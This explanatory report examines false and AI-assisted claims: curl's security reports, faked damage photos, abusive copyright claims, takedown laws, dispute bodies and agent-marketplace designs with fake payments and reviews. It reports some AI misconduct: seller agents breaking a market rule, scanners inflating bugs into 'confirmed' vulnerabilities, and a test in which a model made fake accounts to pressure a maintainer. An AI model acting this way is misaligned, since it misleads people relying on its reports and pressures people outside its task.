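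Sellers' agents often rewrite the text that buyers' agents read. *Toolflation* (2026) describes 20 simulated markets for software tools, run in September 2026 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 as sellers. Each model had 760 turns. Claude rewrote its product description in 98% of them, GPT in 82% and Grok in all of them. Claude's agents also submitted 1,635 descriptions that broke the market's length rule. Rewriting a description isn't lying, but buyers and verifiers have a lot to check when a seller revises its claims every turn.

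### What students and simulated traders can establish

GPT-4o is a poor substitute for a human subject. Lei and colleagues cite work in which models with better reasoning negotiated in more varied ways but did not behave more like humans. TruthMarketTwin therefore provides little evidence of how human sellers would respond to warrants. The experiment by Mehta and colleagues is much better evidence of how human buyers would respond to them.

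For a market of AI agents, though, the students are substitutes for real participants such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o represents only itself, under one set of instructions. The students of 2018 were probably more like the students of today than GPT-4o is like the models of late 2026. In Microsoft's tests, one model ignored every trick and another, on sale in the same year, handed over all of its customers' money, so an average across models would be almost meaningless.

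Ten sellers that run on the same model with nearly the same instructions are closer to one seller copied ten times than to ten independent subjects. Fiala and Husovec counted 35 independent groups of students, while each condition in TruthMarketTwin had five runs. In a real agent marketplace, however, thousands of agents might well run on the same few models, and a trick that fools one of them would quickly fool the rest. Unlike experiments with students, simulations can show this kind of failure.

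Researchers can also push simulated traders towards fraud without the ethical problems of doing so with people, and can read the reasoning that each agent writes before it acts. In TruthMarketTwin, sellers wrote a lot about repairing their reputations when the market had only ratings, and more about quality and truthful marketing when it had warrants. This fits the idea that the rules changed how they approached the problem, although an agent's written reasoning may leave out what drove its choice.

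The students played for small amounts of real money, earning about €18 each for 90 minutes. GPT-4o had no incentive to seek profit beyond its instructions, and it still failed to earn most of the profit available. An agent that a company had trained to maximise income might behave very differently in the same market.

A small change to TruthMarketTwin would test false challenges. Researchers could make the verifier err 5%, 10% or 20% of the time, tell the buyers its error rate, charge them $1 per challenge whether they win or lose, and count the challenges against honest sellers. If the agents challenge only when the expected gain exceeds the fee, false challenges should be rare at 10% and common at 20%. If they are as restrained as the GPT-4o sellers were, there may be few at any error rate. The researchers could then tell the buyers' agents to save their owners as much money as possible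 and repeat the experiment.

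## AI-written claims in working systems

Since 2025, people have used AI to make many kinds of real-world claims, including security reports, requests for compensation, copyright claims and lawsuits. In nearly all the known cases, a person decided to make the claim and AI wrote the text or produced the evidence. The most detailed record comes from curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, including phones, cars and televisions.

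### Security reports to curl

Strangers who find a security flaw in curl can report it to the volunteers and staff who maintain the program. From 2019 until January 2026, they could also earn money for it. Reporters received over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 per vulnerability. The maintainers decide whether a report is right, and they do most of the work a false report creates because they have to investigate it.

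*Death by a thousand slops* (2025), by curl's founder and lead developer Daniel Stenberg, describes the effect of AI on the project's security reports. In the first half of 2025, the project received about two reports a week. About 20% were "AI slop", usually an invented flaw described in convincing technical language. About 5% of all reports identified a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Three or four people worked on each report, for between half an hour and three hours each. If each person spent an hour per report, the team would have spent roughly 66 hours on mistaken reports for every real vulnerability.

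The reporters risked very little. Even a 1% chance of earning $1,150 is worth $11.50, far more than it costs to ask an AI model to look for a flaw. But Stenberg thought many of them sincerely believed they were helping. Others hid their use of AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl changed its form to ask whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then nobody else did. The 20% therefore covers only reports the maintainers could recognise as slop.

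curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. It also left HackerOne, the site that had handled them, but returned in March without the rewards. Reports fell sharply at first. Then they came back at about twice the 2025 rate, and they were much better. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15% to 16%, although almost every reporter was now using AI.

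The end of curl's payments for reports probably doesn't fully explain why the false ones stopped. Asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". His answer leaves out the end of the payments, which probably did discourage some people. But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend, and they are unlikely to have all changed their rewards that spring. Rewards alone don't explain the earlier slop either. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other projects that paid, such as Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose.

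Curl's maintainers spent more time on wrong reports even though a much smaller share of the reports was wrong. Stenberg wrote in May that the project was receiving more than one report a day. At seven a week, a 15% confirmation rate gives about one real vulnerability a week, compared with one every ten weeks in early 2025. Another 43% or so of the reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug. That leaves about three a week that were neither, which is more than the project used to receive in total.

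The team refused all reports in July so that its members could take a holiday. In October, it received about ten a day for several days, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. It then moved the less serious reports to a public page where anyone could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the key maintainers felt "strained, overloaded".

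By then, AI writing was no longer a sign that a report was false. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI, and that slop had practically disappeared since the spring. He mainly complained that reports were too long, with a typical one running to hundreds of lines and often repeating itself. Rejecting every report that looked AI-written would have stopped only about a fifth of the bad reports in early 2025, and in late 2026 it would also have blocked every report of a real vulnerability.

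### Forty-five claims in one email

Most of curl's reports came from people who used AI. On 5 November 2026, however, OSS-Scanner sent the project an automated email with the subject "Disclosing 45 security vulnerabilities in curl". OSS-Scanner is a service that uses Anthropic's software to check important free programs for security flaws. A curl maintainer had signed the project up about a week earlier. The software had searched the code, graded the flaws and written a separate report on each, often with a proposed fix.

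Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards. If the maintainers had followed its advice, they would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 correctly identified something wrong with the code, but the email called them all vulnerabilities, and 40 were not. curl had recently raised its standard for a vulnerability, so it might have accepted a few more of them a year earlier. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability.

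An earlier scan with Mythos, another Anthropic model, had the same fault on a smaller scale. In May it listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", though only the model itself had confirmed them. Stenberg and his colleagues agreed with one, called another an ordinary bug, and found that the other three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

Human reporters exaggerate too. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for anyone to report a flaw as less serious than it is, and reporters have no reason to, because a serious flaw brings more attention and used to bring more money. OSS-Scanner wasn't collecting a reward from curl, so its exaggeration is harder to attribute to money. It may be bad at judging how likely a flaw is to matter in practice. Many flaws that AI models find depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use.

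Rejecting a trivial claim can take a lot of work. In February 2026, a bug's reporter appealed against curl's decision that the bug was too unlikely to cause harm to be listed in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. MITRE, which heard the appeal, asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing with curl in June. There is no sign that AI wrote the appeal, but an AI agent could write one for each of the 36 ordinary bugs in an afternoon.

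Still, curl would be worse off without these tools. In September, an Anthropic employee used OSS-Scanner to find one of the worst curl flaws in years, which could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks. But Stenberg may withdraw from the service if it keeps sending trivial findings.

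### Pictures of damage

A curl maintainer can check a claim by running the code, but a shop that receives a photograph of a broken vase usually has no other evidence, and AI has made such photographs much easier to fake.

In December 2025, WIRED described a Chinese crab seller whose customer sent pictures and videos of dead crabs and got a refund. The seller noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs differed between two videos and that one crab had nine legs. The police concluded that the videos were fake and detained the buyer for eight days.

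Sellers can fake damage too. The Guardian reported in August 2025 that an Airbnb host in New York had accused a guest of causing more than £12,000 of damage. The guest noticed that a crack in a coffee table looked different in two of his photographs. Airbnb first told her to pay £5,314, but reversed the decision and refunded her whole stay after the newspaper asked about the case. She believed the host had altered the pictures with AI or other software, and nobody has publicly established which.

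Both targets knew the objects well enough to spot mistakes, and better image models will make fewer mistakes. The cases don't show how common such claims are. Forter, which sells fraud detection and profits if retailers worry about fakes, estimated that the use of AI-doctored pictures in refund claims rose by more than 15% during 2025. The estimate also has no baseline, so it doesn't show whether there were thousands of these claims or millions.

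### Two folk singers on YouTube

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, found AI-made covers of her songs on her Spotify profile in January 2026. She suspected that someone had taken her YouTube performances and cloned her voice. In March, she learned that a stranger was claiming a share of the income from several of her YouTube videos. The evidence points to two separate incidents, rather than one person copying her with AI and then using the copies to claim the originals.

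Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reconstructs the second one. On 25 March, the day *Rolling Stone* published an article about the fake covers, someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos through Vydia, a distributor with access to Content ID. The videos never became public, but they served as reference files for claims on Campbell's recordings. The songs are old enough to be in the public domain, but Campbell owns her performances of them.

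Roy LaManna, Vydia's founder, denies that AI played any part in the claims. He argues that Content ID needs an exact match, so an AI cover could not have triggered a claim. Content ID also looks for cover versions, so his argument is too strong, but his explanation of what happened is plausible. Campbell hadn't registered her recordings with any matching service, so a stranger could register them first. The claimant needed nothing more advanced than the ordinary mp3 files MediaMuv used to do the same thing in 2017.

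Vydia released the claims and banned the user. LaManna also said that only 0.02% of the more than six million claims Vydia had filed were found invalid. That is about 1,200 claims, and like YouTube's dispute figures, it leaves out false claims that nobody challenged. Vydia has an interest in both the figure and the explanation.

AI may have played a larger part in a case from October 2026. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reported that Media Nov Records, a company founded the previous year, had claimed a five-year-old recording by the musician Samantha Shokin. The company runs 500 YouTube channels, and the ones Gault looked at were full of repetitive electronic music with AI-made pictures. It also sells automated takedown requests and "AI-powered content recognition". Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated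 Claim* (2026) summarises the investigation.

Shokin had recorded "Bre Petrunko", a nineteenth-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video and put a strike on her channel. It then rejected both of her counter-notices and told her to contact Media Nov, which ignored her. When Gault wrote to Media Nov, it dropped the claim within minutes, saying that the video had not "generated revenue or received views", although it had 125,000 views.

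Because YouTube rejected the counter-notices, Media Nov never had to choose between suing and letting the video return. An AI agent could have written Shokin a better counter-notice but could not have made YouTube or Media Nov read it properly.

Media Nov did not tell Gault which of its works had supposedly matched the recording. The claim may have an innocent explanation. Loopmasters sells Shokin's recording as a sample for other musicians, and IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) reports that her vocals had turned up in an electronic track with over four million views. If one of Media Nov's clients had used the same sample, matching software could have wrongly flagged her original as a copy of the client's track. A copyright lawyer Gault interviewed thought Media Nov was probably using AI to find recordings and filing the requests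 automatically, but this is an informed guess, and a person may have approved the request.

### Complaints to courts and regulators

Many AI-written complaints are probably justified. Shah and Levy found that the rise in US lawsuits by people without lawyers came mainly in kinds of case where the hard part is writing a clear account of what happened. In 2025, Weixin Liang and colleagues studied complaints about banks and lenders published by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They estimated that by late 2024, AI had helped write about 18% of the text in these complaints. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees, which fits the idea that AI helps people who find formal writing difficult.

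Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied more than a million such complaints and found that those probably written with the help of AI were more likely to win some relief from the company, such as a refund. Because people who use AI may differ from others in ways that affect the outcome, the researchers also ran experiments, which supported the view that AI made complaints clearer and more persuasive.

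A company may pay $50 to get rid of a well-written complaint that has no merit, so winning relief doesn't prove that a complaint was valid. In Cohen-Sasson's sample from the courts, where a judge examines the claim, AI-style complaints did slightly worse than others. AI appears to help people explain a good case, but it can't make up for missing facts unless someone uses it to invent evidence.

### Tools and autonomous agents

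The cases differ in how much of the work AI did:

| Case | What AI did | Who decided to file |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and bank complaints | Helped to write the text | The person complaining |
| Crabs and coffee table | Made or possibly altered the evidence | The buyer and the host |
| Campbell | Probably nothing in the claims themselves | "Murphy Rider" |
| Shokin | May have matched the recording and filed the request | Media Nov, perhaps through its software |
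| Most reports to curl | Found flaws and wrote much of the text | The reporter |
| OSS-Scanner | Found, graded and described the flaws | Anthropic's service, after curl signed up |

Only OSS-Scanner clearly chose its own claims, and it did so with the target's permission and for no reward. Nearly all the other cases show people using tools. None of these cases shows an AI agent deciding by itself to make a false claim for profit.

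The difference can be small in practice. Stenberg has noticed that some people who submit code changes to curl paste in long AI-written explanations, and he suspects that they don't understand what their agent produced. A person technically files such a contribution, but nobody has checked it.

The clearest example of an AI model abusing such a process on its own comes from a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted.

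## Remedies tried on existing platforms

YouTube, Amazon and the European Union have tried to make false claims harder to file or less profitable. Their remedies include restricting who can use the most powerful tools, holding the disputed money until the dispute is resolved, punishing false claimants, letting an outsider decide, and requiring a deposit from both sides. There is little evidence on how much these remedies have reduced false claims, partly because platforms rarely publish comparable figures from before and after a change.

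### Restricting the most powerful tools

When a copyright owner applies for a stronger tool, YouTube mainly looks for a history of complete and valid removal requests. An applicant it turns down can apply again after 90 days. For the second half of 2023, YouTube published the share of videos for which its reviewers rejected a removal request:

| Tool | Who can use it | Rejected as abuse | Rejected as invalid |
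|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | Anyone with an account | 6.17% | 6.48% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Channels in the revenue-sharing programme; anyone with a valid past request | 0.96% | 4.04% |
| Enterprise form | Owners and firms that YouTube approves | 0.00% | 1.34% |

Claimants needed only one valid request to get access to the Match Tool, yet its abuse rate was less than a sixth of the webform's. So even a light check seems to separate honest claimants from dishonest ones fairly well.

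The check may not have reduced the total amount of abuse, because a liar who can't get into the Match Tool can still use the webform, where 8.6% of requests were abusive in the first half of 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. Limiting the damage is a better argument for restricting access, since a false webform request can't spread to thousands of videos as a bad reference file can. A YouTube team also looks for suspicious reference files. If the owner doesn't respond to a warning, YouTube removes the file and releases every claim that came from it.

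Restricting access to Content ID puts small copyright owners at a disadvantage. A musician without access can ask YouTube to remove copies of her work, but she can't collect the advertising income from those copies without giving an intermediary a share. The intermediaries also weaken the vetting, as MediaMuv's contract with AdRev showed.

TorrentFreak reported that the number of copyright owners eligible for Content ID fell in 2025 while claims rose by 14%. The average active user made about 560,000 claims that year, up from an annual rate of about 450,000 in late 2023. Checking a company only when it applies provides very little evidence that the roughly half a million claims it may make each year are valid.

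### Holding the disputed money

Until 2016, a video with a disputed Content ID claim earned no advertising money for anyone. YouTube now keeps the adverts running and holds the income for whoever wins the dispute. If the uploader disputes the claim within five days, YouTube holds everything the video has earned since the claim began; otherwise, it holds only what the video earns from the day of the dispute.

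Suppose a video earns $600 in its first week and $400 over the rest of the month, and a false claim arrives on the first day. An uploader who disputes the claim at once can recover the full $1,000, but one who doesn't notice it for a week can recover only $400.

The hold plausibly removes a dishonest claimant's reason to drag out a dispute for the full 30 days and lets an uploader object without losing the revenue from a popular video's best weeks. But YouTube published its first dispute figures in 2021, five years after the change, so they can't show whether false claims fell or disputes rose.

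A baseless dispute only delays an honest claimant's payment. The bigger weakness is that the hold starts only when someone disputes a claim, so it would have protected very little of the money MediaMuv took.

Delaying all payments to new claimants would have done more. MediaMuv had been with AdRev for less than two months when a rival rights manager warned YouTube. If YouTube had held every new claimant's first three months of income, it would still have had the money from that contract when the warning came, though it would also have needed to act on the warning. At 5% annual interest, an honest musician who waits three months for $1,000 loses $12.50, but the delay would be much harder on someone who needed the money for rent.

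### Penalties for false notices

Victims of false notices can recover damages and legal fees under section 512(f), but only if they show that the sender knew the notice was false. The best-known case on this requirement lasted eleven years.

In 2007, Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second YouTube video of her toddler dancing to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal Music had it taken down. Lenz sent a counter-notice, had the video restored, and sued Universal for ignoring fair use. In *Lenz v. Universal Music Corp.* (2015), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice. But it also ruled that the owner needs only a sincere belief that the use is unlawful, even if that belief is unreasonable. The two sides settled in 2018, before trial.

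Under this rule, a record label isn't liable if it glances at a video and sincerely reaches the wrong conclusion about fair use, but it may be liable if it never considers fair use. It is unclear how the rule applies to software, which has no sincere beliefs. In its first opinion, the court suggested that a copyright owner might meet the requirement by using algorithms to sort its notices, but it removed that passage when it amended the opinion in 2016.

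Victims of false takedown notices may recover little in damages even when they clearly win in court. In *Automattic v. Steiner* (2015), a student journalist and the company that hosted his blog sued the press officer of a campaign group over a false notice against an interview. The press officer never responded, and the court awarded $25,084. The damages were $960 for the journalist's time and $1,860 for the host's staff time. The remaining $22,264, about eight times the damages, was for legal fees. A victim without a company as co-plaintiff would have had little reason to sue.

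Section 512(f) may still deter companies with money and a reputation to lose. It is much less of a threat to people who hide their names or live abroad, such as the T-shirt sellers whom Google sued. Platforms can act faster than courts, and YouTube closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempts to abuse its copyright tools. But someone with as many online identities as Christopher Brady can lose one and keep making false claims under the others.

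Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act, without waiting for a court, against anyone who frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" notices. The platform must warn the sender, and then stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. The same rule covers people who frequently file baseless complaints about the platform's decisions, so it restrains the targets of notices as well as the senders. The platform must consider how many bad notices a person sent, what share were bad, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended.

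The share of a sender's reports that are bad matters because judging by the number alone would penalise the busiest senders. Link-Busters could have sent Google up to 32 million bad reports in 2025 even with an error rate below 1%. A saboteur who sends 100 reports, all false, does less damage but deserves a suspension far more.

Article 23 is probably most useful against crude, repeated abuse under one name. It would do little against forged ownership records, because a claim like MediaMuv's doesn't look manifestly unfounded. Platforms subject to the Act must report how many suspensions they impose, but a low number could mean that the rule deters abuse or that platforms seldom use it.

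### Outside dispute bodies

Article 21 of the same Act lets users take a platform's decision to a certified dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but doesn't accept copyright cases. After a user files a dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the content and checks whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre can decide for the user by default. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the Centre's decision.

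Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and took an average of 65 days to decide a case. These are the main types:

| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
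| Removal of the user's content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up after a complaint | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

The Centre overturned 59% of the decisions it could properly review. People choose which decisions to challenge, so this isn't the platforms' overall error rate. More than a third of the reviewed cases came from three organisations that campaign against hate speech or monitor it in the media, and they won 68% of the time. Without their cases, the rate would be roughly 54%.

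The other 7,378 decisions, 72% of the total, were defaults. If defaults count as wins for the user, the Centre ruled against the platform in 88% of all decisions, mostly because the platform did not reply. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reported a similar combined figure for the Centre's first 1,500 rulings, over three-quarters of which went against the platforms.

Platforms cooperated least in disputes over suspended accounts, where users often have the most to lose. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. YouTube sent nothing during the Centre's first reporting period, so the Centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn. But YouTube later signed a data-sharing agreement with the Centre, which then reviewed 227 cases of content that YouTube had left up.

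Platforms often don't act on rulings against them. The Centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Some users do get results. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, and Meta restored it in March after the Centre ruled for the photographer. A default ruling from the Centre takes effect only if the company that ignored the case cooperates, whereas on YouTube a claimant who ignores a dispute automatically loses the claim.

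Users pay nothing, and the Centre planned to fund itself by charging social media companies for each case, as RTÉ (2025) reported. If a company pays the same fee whether or not it sends the content, the fee gives it no reason to send it. Under Article 21, a user who loses doesn't have to repay the platform's fees unless they clearly acted in bad faith. This protects people with honest but weak cases, but it also lets a persistent complainer increase the fees a platform pays. The Act does allow a platform to refuse to take part in a second dispute about the same content on the same grounds.

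The outside body in Fiala and Husovec's laboratory game could enforce its rulings and make the losing provider compensate the creator. Appeals Centre Europe can do neither, so it probably improves accuracy less than that body did.

Far more people get decisions reversed by appealing to the platform itself than by appealing to an outside body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that by February 2026, EU users had contested 165 million moderation decisions this way, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. An outside body might still improve those internal reviews if platforms expected it to catch their mistakes, but the published totals don't show whether that has happened.

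### Deposits on Amazon and UMA

Amazon uses deposits for some patent disputes. Under its Patent Evaluation Express procedure, a patent owner can claim that a product infringes its patent. Amazon removes the listing if the seller doesn't respond within three weeks. If the seller contests the claim, each side deposits $4,000 and a neutral patent lawyer decides whether the product probably infringes. The winner gets its $4,000 back, and the lawyer keeps the loser's.

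This is much cheaper than a patent lawsuit, which can easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Unlike the sender of a copyright notice, a patent owner with a weak case risks losing a deposit, but the owner pays it only if a seller contests the claim. Suppose a seller has a 75% chance of winning and would pay her own lawyer $5,000. Her expected cost is $6,000, including a one-in-four chance of losing her $4,000 deposit, so contesting the claim makes sense only if the listing is worth more than $8,000 to her. A patent owner who targets smaller sellers can therefore win many cases by default without risking any money.

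The seller's defences are also limited. She can argue that her product doesn't infringe, but she can challenge the patent's validity only on limited grounds, such as an earlier court ruling. She can go to court instead, which became easier in 2024, when the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled in *SnapRays v. Lighting Defense Group* that a Utah seller could sue a patent owner in Utah because the owner had used Amazon's procedure against the seller. Amazon's evaluations are private, so outsiders can't compare them with court rulings to see how often they are right.

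UMA, a blockchain system, uses deposits to settle questions of fact. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, uses it to decide many of its markets. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a deposit, typically $750, and others have about two hours to challenge the answer with a deposit of their own. If nobody does, the answer stands. On Polymarket, a first challenge leads to a new proposal, and a second leads to a vote by holders of UMA's tokens. The winning side gets back its deposit and half of the loser's.

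In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April resolved to yes, although the two countries didn't sign a deal until 30 April. Bettors had put more than $7 million into the market. Some accused one large token holder of using several accounts to cast about a quarter of the votes on the outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its guidance but refused to refund anyone, saying that the market had not malfunctioned.

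Whether or not that voter acted dishonestly, a $750 deposit is tiny compared with $7 million in bets. A larger deposit wouldn't have solved the problem either. Deposits work only if whoever decides who forfeits them is reliable, and someone who can swing the vote gets the deposit back. UMA also fines voters who end up in the minority, so a voter who expects the others to choose a wrong answer does best by voting with them.

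In August 2025, UMA's token holders voted to let only a few dozen approved accounts propose answers for Polymarket, though anyone could still challenge those answers. The system was designed to rely on deposits instead of trust, but with this change it returned to vetting proposers. The restriction should reduce careless and dishonest proposals, but it doesn't change who votes when a dispute reaches the final stage.

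### What delays cost copyright owners

Copyright owners object to most of these remedies because anything that slows down false claims can also slow down true ones. *Robots, Pirates, and the Rise of the Automated Takedown Regime* (Carpou, 2016) cites estimates that film piracy cost between $6.1 billion and $20.5 billion a year. Such estimates are rough, since nobody knows how many people who pirated films would otherwise have paid for them.

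Copyright owners reported 784 million Anna's Archive links to Google. Spending one minute checking each link by hand would have taken 13 million hours, the work of about 6,500 people for a year. A $1 deposit per link would have tied up $784 million, while the pirates could have opened another site for a few dollars.

Carpou argues that automated notices are the most efficient way to deal with this much infringement, so she would keep them but improve the scanning and make it easier for people to contest mistakes. That seems right for a site that offers almost nothing but pirated books. But one wrong claim against a musician's channel can take away a month's income, and a slower check would harm the claimant far less than that.

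Automation has also earned owners money they would otherwise have missed. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that Content ID had paid them about $12 billion by the end of 2024. Some of that went to people like Batista and Teran, but owners who depend on the rest would reasonably resist paying a deposit on every claim.

### The Take It Down Act

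U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) prioritizes speed in removing intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. The law covers both real images and realistic fakes, including those made with AI.

The person in the image, or someone authorised to act for them, has to sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and briefly state a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent. The rules don't require a statement under penalty of perjury or provide a counter-notice for the person who posted the image. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that the law also sets no penalty for bad-faith requests.

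A platform that fails to comply with the removal rules faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces them (FTC, 2026). If a picture is worth $1 to its host, the host would do better to remove it when the chance of that penalty for leaving it up is greater than about one in 53,000. For copyright, the same calculation gave a threshold of one in 750.

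That comparison exaggerates the pressure somewhat, since the FTC can't pursue every ignored request and the law penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply". The protection for wrongful removals is also limited to those made in good faith where the facts make unlawful publication apparent, so it may not cover a platform that deletes a landscape photograph because it was reported as intimate. But lawsuits over wrongful removals rarely succeed, so removal is still the safer choice.

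The law professor Jess Miers calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship" in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025). Someone could use it to request the removal of lawful adult material, or of a news photograph that isn't intimate. A platform may reject such a request, but it has only two days to find out who sent the request and whether the person in the picture consented.

There are good reasons for the 48-hour limit. People can copy an intimate image thousands of times while a platform investigates, and a victim may fear that employers or relatives will find it. An automatic right to restore the image after a counter-notice, as in section 512 of copyright law, would let an abuser put it back until the victim went to court. That is a strong argument against copying the counter-notice, but it doesn't justify leaving out a penalty for lying. Congress could have kept the limit, punished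 people who knowingly send false requests, and required platforms to review contested removals while the image stayed down.

Platforms' duties began on 19 May 2026. The FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools create fake sexual images of real people, because the companies appeared to offer no way to request removal. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to report platforms that miss the deadline. These steps show that the agency is pressing for compliance, but they don't show how many victims have had their images removed or how many requests were false.

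The FTC's complaint site will produce a one-sided record because it collects complaints about images that platforms left up, but not about lawful images they removed. Techdirt therefore calls for platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they reject and how many removals they later reverse. The law doesn't require platforms to publish these figures or to hear appeals. Without a right to appeal, a count of reversals would miss every lawful image whose owner had no way to object.

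## Designs proposed for agent marketplaces

AI agents that trade across the open internet may have no company between them that can hold disputed money, close accounts and reverse its own mistakes, as YouTube or Amazon can. Since May 2025, developers have been publishing the parts of a marketplace separately: a way to pay, a register of names and reviews, and an escrow contract that holds a buyer's money until somebody approves the work. All three run on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Google, Visa and Mastercard have also begun to adapt card payments for agents.

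### Paying with x402

x402 lets software buy things on the web without an account or a card. An agent might ask a website for a weather forecast. The site replies with its price and an old web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". The agent signs a transfer for that amount, usually in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the transfer to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

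The signature proves that whoever holds the agent's key agreed to pay a certain sum to a certain wallet. It doesn't prove that the forecast arrived, or that the buyer and the seller are different people. The facilitator never returns money, so an unhappy buyer can only ask the seller for a refund. This protects sellers from false refund claims but leaves buyers with no protection from dishonest sellers.

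Most x402 payments don't look like trade. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million payments made from September 2025 to June 2026 on Base, a blockchain associated with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. They totaled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money stayed within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% passed between wallets that seemed to be linked, usually because the same source had funded them. In one campaign, three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other in November 2025.

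Some of the linked payments may be innocent, because a company that manages wallets for many customers' agents would leave a similar trail. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for genuine trade, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments from apparently unconnected buyers to services that advertise in the main x402 catalogue. Someone who fakes a payment spends almost nothing, since the money comes back and the facilitator pays the fee of about a quarter of a cent.

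### Names and reviews under ERC-8004

Fake payments matter to a marketplace because a payment record is the obvious way to show that a reviewer was a real customer. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a draft standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, was designed to work with such records. It proposed an identity registry that gives each agent a permanent number, a reputation registry that stores customers' feedback, and a validation registry that records independent checks of an agent's work.

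An entry in the identity registry proves that somebody registered an agent, but not who that person is. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3% to 15% had a valid file that listed at least one service. An agent's identity is also a transferable token, so a dishonest seller could buy an old identity with good reviews instead of starting again under a new one.

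An entry in the reputation registry proves only that a particular wallet posted a particular score. The August 2025 draft required a seller's agent to authorise customers before they could leave feedback. The version now in use lets any wallet rate an agent, except those of the agent's own owner and operators. The earlier rule would have kept out malicious strangers, though a seller could still have authorised wallets it secretly owned.

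At least 98.7% of the reviews on each blockchain had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. One perfect score from a new wallet was enough to raise the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100, at a cost of 0.27 cents on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum. Ruining an average is just as cheap, because the registry accepts very large negative ratings. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero.

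Xiong and colleagues suspect that 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, belong to coordinated groups. On Base, removing these reviewers would leave 87% of rated agents with no reviews. The test flags wallets that were first funded by the same source, so it may also flag honest customers of a single wallet company. The study doesn't measure whether anyone lost money because of the fake reviews, but there was little to steal, since the typical agent on Base had received only 70 cents in x402 payments.

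Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians instead of averages, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring proof of a payment or task. The payment rule would fail by itself, because a seller could pay itself 32 cents from each of 100 wallets, get the money back, and have 100 reviews from apparently real customers. It works better with their recommendation to treat wallets with the same source of funds as one reviewer.

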